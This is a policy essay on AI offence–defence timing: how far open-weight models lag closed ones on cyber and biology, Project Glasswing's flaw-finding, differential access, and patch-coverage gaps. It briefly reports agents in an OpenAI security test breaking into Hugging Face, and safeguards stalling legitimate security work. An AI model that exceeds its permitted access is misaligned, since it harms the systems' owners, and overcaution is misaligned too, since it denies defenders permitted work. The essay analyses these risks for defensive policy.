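Developers can also catch up through distillation, training one model on another's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with an Anthropic model.

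The largest developers don't always reach a capability first, however. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A small team might therefore be the first to build a dangerous specialised tool in biology. A large developer can also release a model before discovering that it has a dangerous capability. In either case, defenders may get no head start.

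### When does a lead protect other people?

A developer with the best model can use it to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works only while the developer's lead gives it an advantage over attackers. If performance reaches a ceiling, the leaders stop improving while others catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A leader might still have an advantage near a ceiling because it can run many more copies of its model.

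A ceiling is less worrying in cybersecurity if defenders have already fixed every vulnerability there is to find. In biology, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. Defenders would also have to test, produce and deliver any cure, and with COVID-19 vaccines those steps took far longer than the design.

Defenders may also need permission from those they protect. An automated system that protects a company needs access to its networks and may have to act without waiting for staff. A system that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages, which many would reasonably refuse to allow.

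### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the index to measure general ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of it for cyber skills. Two government bodies run their own tests. Britain's AISI published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in December. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese open-weight model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

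| Source and date | Ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | 5 months |

The last row compares Claude Mythos 5, from June, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks, but neither completed AISI's hardest one. Both Astra models had already taken over Zero Energy, which AISI had called its hardest network a week earlier. This is an example of the performance effect, since the best closed models were already more capable by the time an open-weight model caught up with Mythos 5.

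Estimates differ on whether the lag is longer for cyber skills than for general ones. Epoch AI's figures suggest that it is, but its general and cyber estimates were made almost five months apart. CAISI tested one model on both and found a shorter lag for cyber skills.

Estimates of the lag depend on the tests used, even for a single model. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks and more than seven on a simulated network. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

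The length of the head start also depends on how reliable a model has to be. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a weakly defended company, in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it about three months earlier. Kimi K3 averaged only 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

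Most of these lags are measured from one release date to another. As Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out, American companies often spend months testing a model before releasing it, so their real lead is longer. Other defenders benefit from the extra time only if the company lets them use the model before release.

Open-weight models can also make attacks cheaper. AISI compared the costs of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

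### Is the lag different in biology?

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models at about four months. That matches Epoch AI's general figure, so it may not be a separate measurement for biology. SecureBio has since built a biology index using Epoch AI's method, which could provide a separate measurement.

Many existing tests are too easy to show how far open-weight models lag. In CAISI's assessment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions, close to Claude Mythos Preview's 92.9%. On a test of building software attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent progress is concentrated in the hard ones.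 Open-weight models may have caught up on textbook knowledge and still be well behind on the skills that matter most for weapons.

The difference in safeguards is clearer. In SecureBio's tests, the most cautious model refused almost all dangerous biology questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half, and users can remove even those refusals. When the head start ends in biology, the public gets the capability with much weaker safeguards.

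### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Project Glasswing was the first large test of a deliberate head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. *Project Glasswing and Cybersecurity* (Johnston, 2026) lists Apple, Microsoft and Google among the launch partners. The project had about 50 partners by late May. In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It did not publish how many the partners had fixed.

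Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects and gave fuller figures for those.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Checked by security specialists | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that projects had asked to receive unchecked. If the specialists' findings hold for the rest, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and the projects had patched about 2% of them. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

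Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Some patches had probably gone uncounted. But volunteers were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that could repair their own code did much better, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a different Anthropic model.

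In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier wrote that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But withholding them also meant that outsiders could not check most of the results while the head start lasted.

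In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards. It had said in May that it was waiting for better safeguards, but it did not require defenders to fix a set share of the flaws first, so the release date did not depend on how many people were protected. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it promised to shift its help from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. The May figures suggest that this was the right change.

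OpenAI followed a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra. It gave a small group of testers the model's advanced cyber abilities first and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The announcement included no figures for flaws found or fixed, so it does not show how much the early access achieved.

Even an open-weight developer has tried giving defenders a head start. In August, Z.ai let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). By mid-October, Epoch AI was listing it as the leading open-weight model on cyber skills, so those partners had a head start of at most about two months.

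### Who should get access?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) calls this approach differential access. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* proposes three levels, which become stricter as a model's cyber abilities become more dangerous.

| Level | Risk of the capability | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower | Everyone, with active encouragement for important defenders |
| Manage Access | Medium | A controlled group, with some defenders given priority |
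| Deny by Default | Higher | Selected defenders only |

Defenders get some access at every level. Glasswing began close to Deny by Default. Anthropic's current arrangements are closer to Manage Access, because security teams can apply to use *Claude Mythos 5.2* while the public gets the version with safeguards.

One objection is that somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. A cloud company is easy to identify, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them. Few of the schools hit in the PaperCut attacks would appear on a list of the world's most important defenders. Such schools can benefit if their suppliers have access, but only after the schools install the resulting patches.

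Governments can also overrule a developer's choice. Export controls made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable for a time this summer, and when they ended, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations. A defender whose access depends on a foreign company and its government can't count on keeping it for the whole head start.

Open-weight models avoid both problems. When agents taking an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing the weights of dangerous models, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in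 a week but a hospital can't. The incident shows that an open-weight model can be useful in an emergency, but not that defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

A head start against an attacker would also end immediately if that attacker stole a leading model's weights, and Pilz and colleagues warn that states, competitors or major terrorist groups may try to do so. Letting more organisations use a model through its developer's service adds less to this danger than giving them the weights would, but it does create more accounts that someone could misuse or break into.

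Safeguards can slow defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might pause or stop legitimate security work, especially long tasks, and that it expected this to happen more often at launch than it ultimately wanted. Programmes for approved users reduce the problem, but defenders have to wait for approval, which attackers using a downloaded open-weight model don't need.

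### Is the lead long enough to install the fixes?

Suppose defenders get a new model on day 0 and report a serious flaw on day 30. Anthropic reported that serious flaws found with Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so the patch is ready on day 44. Customers then have to install it. Verizon found a median installation time of 43 days, and Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to use.

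A median gives the time to 50% coverage. The estimates of the time to 90% coverage assume that half of the remaining customers install the patch in each further period of that length. The protection gap is the time to 90% coverage minus the head start, for which the table uses AISI's range of four to seven months (122 to 213 days).

| | Median of 43 days | Median of 87 days |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage after 4 months | 72% | 46% |
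| Coverage after 7 months | 93% | 74% |
| Date of 90% coverage | Day 187 | Day 333 |
| Gap with a 4-month head start | 65 days | 211 days |
| Gap with a 7-month head start | −26 days | 120 days |

Protecting 90% of customers in time requires both faster patching and a longer head start. With Moody's figure, the head start would have to last about eleven months.

Several of these assumptions are optimistic for defenders. Most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were still unreported in late May, and every month of delay in reporting adds a month to the gap. The two-week average for patches leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet, and Verizon's figure probably does too. Customers with old equipment may never install the patch. But a company that runs its software centrally can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, and in that case the lead may be ample.

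Publishing a patch can also make an attack possible sooner. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox flaws after the fixes were public but before users had received them. For such flaws, the defenders' head start ends when the fix becomes public.

New models also keep restarting the process. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after Mythos Preview. If a model that good at finding new flaws arrived every five months, and each left customers exposed for 120 days, they would be exposed for about four months out of every five. If each left them exposed for 211 days, the periods of exposure would overlap. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reconsidered their risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a wave of serious flaws in October, and expects the rise in discovered flaws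 to take a long time to level off.

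## Can societies change the order on purpose?

Governments have sometimes held back a dangerous technology or brought a protective one forward, but there are few clear cases where this made the protection arrive first. In 2026 companies, foundations and governments committed large sums to programmes for protecting against AI-enabled harm. Most are too new to have shown results.

### How the idea developed

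In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that it is probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that some people violate may still do enough to protect the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a weapon that copies itself. People have some influence, though, over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. He called this differential technological development.

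One of his examples was nanotechnology, in which machines build things atom by atom. He wanted defences in place before many independent powers could get the offensive version, because a technology is extremely hard to contain once many people have it. In terms of the protection gap, he wanted G to be negative for small and numerous actors. For biology he recommended vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and governments are still working through a similar list 24 years later.

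The order of inventions often depends heavily on chance. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages. If people had invented vaccines first, they could have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts less weight on delay. Ord accepts that stopping a risky technology may be too difficult, but suggests that speeding up work on protection relative to work on the technology could still reduce the risk.

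*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea for research funders and regulators. It sorts helpful technologies by how they reduce risk. The older examples in the table come from Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, and the AI examples are illustrations.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Older example | Possible example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons | Safeguards on a model |
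| Defensive technology | Limits the harm without changing the risky technology | Seat belts | Software patches |
| Substitute technology | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels | A medical model that can't help design pathogens |

Sandbrink and colleagues cite low-emission energy as a precedent, because governments have promoted it to limit climate change. The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help after some harmful technologies have spread widely. In 2024 they published a peer-reviewed version under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, which keeps the main argument.

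Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a more political form in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Buterin thinks that delaying most technology does great harm, but that AI deserves unusual care. He proposes "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his objection to plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". On this he disagrees with Bostrom, who in 2002 counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk. Bostrom also thought that a coalition of states might, as a last resort, have to use force against a country that refused to regulate a catastrophic technology.

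*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, by the research organisation Forethought, applies the idea to separate abilities of AI. Many proposals for an international AI project would give it control of all training above a certain amount of computing. Forethought would restrict only large training runs that aim to automate AI research or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Governments would also pay for AI that helps people forecast events, analyse policies and reach agreements. Forethought accepts that the restrictions might miss a dangerous ability, or that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to gain a forbidden one. Retraining is an especially serious problem for open-weight models.

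### When does delay help?

Delaying a harmful capability shortens the protection gap only if defenders use the extra time. In the earlier example, small groups gained a harmful capability 24 months before protection reached 90% coverage. If a government delays the capability by a year and defenders keep working, the gap falls to 12 months. If defenders don't start until the capability appears, both dates move a year later and the gap is still 24 months.

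Governments have had some success with bans. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people, and the ban took effect in 1998. The Red Cross called it the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. But few armies seem to have wanted such lasers, and some have since developed weapons that dazzle people or blind sensors, so it is hard to say how much the ban achieved. A 1977 treaty against changing the weather for military purposes is even weaker evidence that bans work, because nobody has yet found a militarily useful way to do it.

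In the 1990s the US government used export controls to slow the spread of advanced encryption. The controls largely failed, because the code was easy to copy and online commerce was growing. Their failure was probably fortunate, since encryption became one of the main protections for people online.

Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single body can set and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. None of the bans Sandberg studied was completely effective. Training the best AI models requires huge computing centres, which makes control easier, but a great many people want the results. A model that anyone can download is almost as hard to control as encryption was, so any delay has to come before a developer publishes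 the model's weights.

Slowing everything could make people less safe. In a model from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organisations use the latest science, while small ones use science that is *T* years old. If science grows by a fraction *g* each year, the ratio of large organisations' protective capabilities to small ones' offensive capabilities is

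(s/o) × (1 + g)^T

Here *s* is how much of science is useful for protection, and *o* is how much is useful for attack. If *s* and *o* are equal and small organisations are ten years behind, the ratio is 1.22 when science grows by 2% a year and 1.48 when it grows by 4%, so faster growth favours the large organisations.

AI weakens this result if it helps small organisations catch up. If it gives them a share *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the ratio becomes

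(s/o) ÷ [x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)^T]

With *x* at 0.5, doubling growth from 2% to 4% raises the ratio only from 1.10 to 1.19. With *x* at 1, faster growth has no effect. The model also measures what large organisations can do, not how many people they have protected. It provides a reasonable argument against slowing all of science, but a much weaker one against holding back a single dangerous AI model while hospitals and water companies install patches.

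### Paying for protection

Governments can speed up an invention by spending heavily on it. Sandberg thinks the Apollo and Manhattan projects each brought their technology forward by a decade or more. But he considers them poor models because both grew out of military rivalry and took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

Solar power, a more peaceful example, was too expensive to compete at first, but persistent work changed that. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments have doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, cut the price by 89%. Early buyers therefore made panels cheaper for later ones, though this pattern alone doesn't show how much of the fall governments caused.

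Protection against rare disasters may not follow the same path. People want electricity every day, so sales of cheap solar panels can grow without much help. But few people want a respirator before a pandemic starts, so low prices alone may not produce a stockpile. Substitutes can also create new risks. *The low‐carbon risk society* describes 12 risk trade-offs each for solar power, electric cars and energy-saving renovations.

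A funder who offers a prize pays for a result and lets competitors choose the method. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest of this kind, produced working tools for repairing software but did not reward anyone for getting the repairs installed.

An advance purchase commitment applies at a later stage. Buyers promise to pay for a product before it exists, or before manufacturers have built enough capacity, so that companies can invest without fearing that nobody will buy. That fear is reasonable. Moulange reports in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that GlaxoSmithKline worked on a tuberculosis vaccine for 24 years, then largely shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine based on the same technology.

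In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries, and manufacturers then supplied vaccines for well over 100 million children. Companies were already developing these vaccines, so the promise probably did more to expand coverage than to encourage invention. That is still useful, because expanding coverage usually takes longer than invention.

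A government could promise to buy respirators or sequencing capacity, but not a vaccine against an unknown pathogen. Forethought suggests promising to buy helpful AI systems once they reach a given score on technical tests, but developers could tune their models to those tests.

### Rules and early preparation

A rule works better if it applies to a few companies that everyone else depends on. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some gamblers found ways around the law, but Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of an online gambling market aimed at Americans. DNA screening relies on the same principle, because suppliers are far fewer than customers. The new US policy loses part of this advantage because it covers only buyers with federal research money.

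Requiring a protection also doesn't ensure that people use it. The United States began fitting electronic locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces resented the locks, took many years to adopt them fully, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

Quantum-safe encryption is the clearest example of preparing for a foreseeable threat. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption people used when the threat became clear. Cryptographers designed replacements before anyone had built such a machine, and the US standards agency NIST published its first finished standards for them in 2024. Cryptographers could start early because they knew which mathematical problems the machine would solve. People preparing for a new pathogen rarely have such precise information.

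Even here, protection could arrive too late for some people. Suppose a medical record must stay secret for 15 years, and a quantum computer powerful enough to break its encryption arrives in 10. A thief can copy the encrypted record today and read it then, five years before the secrecy should end. Installing better encryption in year 9 would protect new messages but not the stolen copy.

### Can anyone tell which technology protects?

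In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military value, and censors allowed him to publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design a stealth bomber. If Cold War military censors could not recognise a military technology, modern grant-makers will sometimes misjudge how research could be used too.

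Sandberg thinks prediction is more reliable when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be unusually destructive. Moulange also repeats a useful question from Jason Matheny, who heads RAND: how long would a rival state or a terrorist group need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it?

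A deeper difficulty is deciding which technologies count as protective. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives several examples on which thoughtful people disagree. Nuclear forces that can retaliate after an attack threaten terrible destruction, but they may also deter attacks. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or might give companies and governments influence over users' minds. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who plans to vaccinate only their own side and then release the disease.

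People's judgements about which technologies are protective also change. In 2002, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of nanotechnology weapons and the development of adequate defences. Nielsen objects that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective, though he finds it plausible that protection may eventually depend on it.

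Nielsen doubts that the category is defined well enough to guide long-term decisions. But he accepts that flame-retardant building materials and better aircraft safety clearly reduce risk, and he recommends that independent people regularly reassess the harder cases. This suggests favouring protections with a direct and limited effect. Moulange makes a similar distinction within biology. AI that designs proteins can help make medicines or weapons, whereas tools that trace an engineered pathogen to its source mostly help defenders. Respirators are even easier to classify because they are hard to use as weapons.

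### Can protection backfire?

A protection can increase danger by making its owner bolder, as critics of missile shields fear. The risk is smaller when everyone has the protection, because nobody gains an advantage over a rival. This is a reason to share vaccine technology and plans for clean air, but a poor reason to publish unpatched software flaws.

Protective technology can also strengthen oppressive governments. Methods that stop criminals from misusing a model could also stop dissidents from getting round a censor's model. Surveillance is the hardest case, since it could help police find someone planning an attack but also help a dictator find opponents. Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Buterin's preference for decentralised protections is a good partial answer, because filters and patches can protect people without giving anyone power over them. But defenders may need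 some central monitoring to catch a small group before it acts.

If one country delays, another may take the lead. Bostrom himself pointed out that a ban achieves little if less scrupulous countries carry on. This is less of a problem when one company or country controls something everyone needs. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines for making advanced chips, and the United States has used this to restrict sales to China since 2018. Nielsen thinks a rival might need more than a decade to copy the technology. Forethought suggests that other countries would have less reason to race if they could still use most of AI's helpful abilities.

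Speeding up protection doesn't require everyone to agree. If five independent funders each have a 30% chance of backing a good protection, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. The same effect makes it hard to prevent the release of a dangerous tool. If 20 developers could each release it, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one will release it. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse, and points out that it becomes an advantage when the project is beneficial.

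Acceleration alone may not be enough, however. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology with only light regulation, because the technology would have to work in every important field. If four fields each had an independent 80% chance of adequate protection, the chance that all four were protected would be only 41%. This is a strong objection to treating defensive technology as a complete solution, but a vaccine or a patch that reduces one of the risks can still be worth paying for. The paper accepts that this approach could prevent some of the risks.

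### Who is paying?

Several large commitments date from 2026. The UK is funding a £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI's largest commitment is US$1 billion for cyberdefence, which will go first to organisations that run essential services in the United States (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*).

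| Funder | Purpose | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| British government | AI biosecurity laboratory | £100 million |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | The same laboratory | Up to £200 million in credits and model access |
| OpenAI | Cyberdefence of essential services | $1 billion, including AI tools, training and technical help |
| OpenAI Foundation | Resilience to AI, including biology and cybersecurity | More than $130 million in grants |

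These sums aren't directly comparable, because credits and model access can help scientists analyse data but can't pay for laboratory staff or a stockpile of respirators. The foundation was still finalising its grants when OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba described them in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion across several programmes over the following year, and a combined $25 billion on resilience and medical research in later years.

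The foundation has also given SecureBio $17.2 million to expand its monitoring for new pathogens and get results sooner. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists an earlier grant of $570,000 for SecureBio's early-warning project, so the new grant is about 30 times as large. SecureBio also evaluates OpenAI's models, so the grant creates a possible conflict of interest. SecureBio says the money funds a separate part of its work and will not influence its evaluations.

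A smaller OpenAI grant supports the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of 14 organisations the company chose from more than 400 applicants. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that the grant will pay for an international system for sharing information about AI-related biological threats.

The private investor Entrepreneur First set up a programme for founders of defensive businesses. According to 80,000 Hours, it pays their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each new company.

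Government policy has been less consistent. Britain is also funding Cyber Shield, and the United States has tightened DNA screening. But in 2025 the US health department cancelled mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly four times the $130 million in grants from the OpenAI Foundation. Total spending on a protection can therefore fall even while a new fund grows.

### Getting tools to defenders

Moulange, who works on biosecurity, thinks defensive acceleration most often fails at the last of three steps. Funders choose an important field, develop technologies that favour defence, and then have to make sure that defenders become faster or better at their work. Researchers often publish an AI tool that they say will speed up vaccine development without asking whether vaccine developers need it. The tool may be worse than what the developers already use, or take a month to install because the instructions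 are poor.

When Moulange wrote this in 2025, many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from the major AI companies. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme that addresses part of this complaint by giving approved developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, and help getting started. The first users include a company that screens DNA orders and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on medical countermeasures. The announcement is evidence that these users have access, but it describes what they hope to do, so it doesn't yet show that the programme has improved protection.

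A month later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a plan to build defences "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". Bostrom proposed almost exactly this, but OpenAI's plan sets no date or target for coverage. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail the best models in biology by about four months. If so, trials and manufacturing will usually take longer than that lead.

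OpenAI promises to measure whether its tools improve real preparedness. Moulange recommends randomised trials with professional defenders, similar to those that test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. A trial could give a new model to half of the outbreak teams and compare how quickly and accurately the two halves identify a simulated disease. Such measurements matter because repairs can fall far behind discoveries, as they did in Project Glasswing.

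### Has anyone changed the order?

Showing that deliberate effort changed the order requires evidence that harm would otherwise have come first, that protection reached enough people in time, and that it did so because of that effort. Few cases meet all three conditions.

| Case | Which came first? | Did deliberate effort matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | The ban came before use in battle | Unclear, because demand was low |
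| British radar | Protection came before the mass daytime raids of 1940, but after the first raids | Very probably |
| Solar power | Damage from fossil fuels | Yes, but only after the harm had begun |
| Pneumococcal vaccines | The disease | Probably, by widening coverage |
| Quantum-safe encryption | The new encryption came before a machine that could break the old kind | Yes for the invention, but coverage is incomplete |

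British radar is the best evidence that a government can deliberately get a defence ready before an attack. The Air Ministry risked wasting money by ordering the whole chain of radar stations before its trial stations were ready. If it had waited, Britain might well have faced the raids of 1940 with large gaps in its warning system.

This record probably leaves out some successes. If a ban prevents a weapon from being built, people may later conclude that nobody wanted it. But not every weapon that never appeared counts as a success, since most ideas for weapons fail even without a ban.

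Zaremba cites fire and electricity as precedents for resilience. He estimates that people took thousands of years to make fire reasonably safe and decades to do the same for electricity, and in both cases many died first. These examples show that societies can build very good protections, but they are poor evidence that societies can build them before the harm occurs.

The evidence is therefore fairly good that governments can bring a protection forward by years, but there is very little evidence that they can do so at the pace of AI. Britain had 66 months between the discovery of radar and the heavy raids. In cybersecurity, defenders get a head start of four to seven months, at most about a tenth as long. A government that waits for a dangerous model to appear before ordering respirators or replacing old hospital computers will probably be too late, so it has to act while the need is still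 uncertain, as the Air Ministry did.
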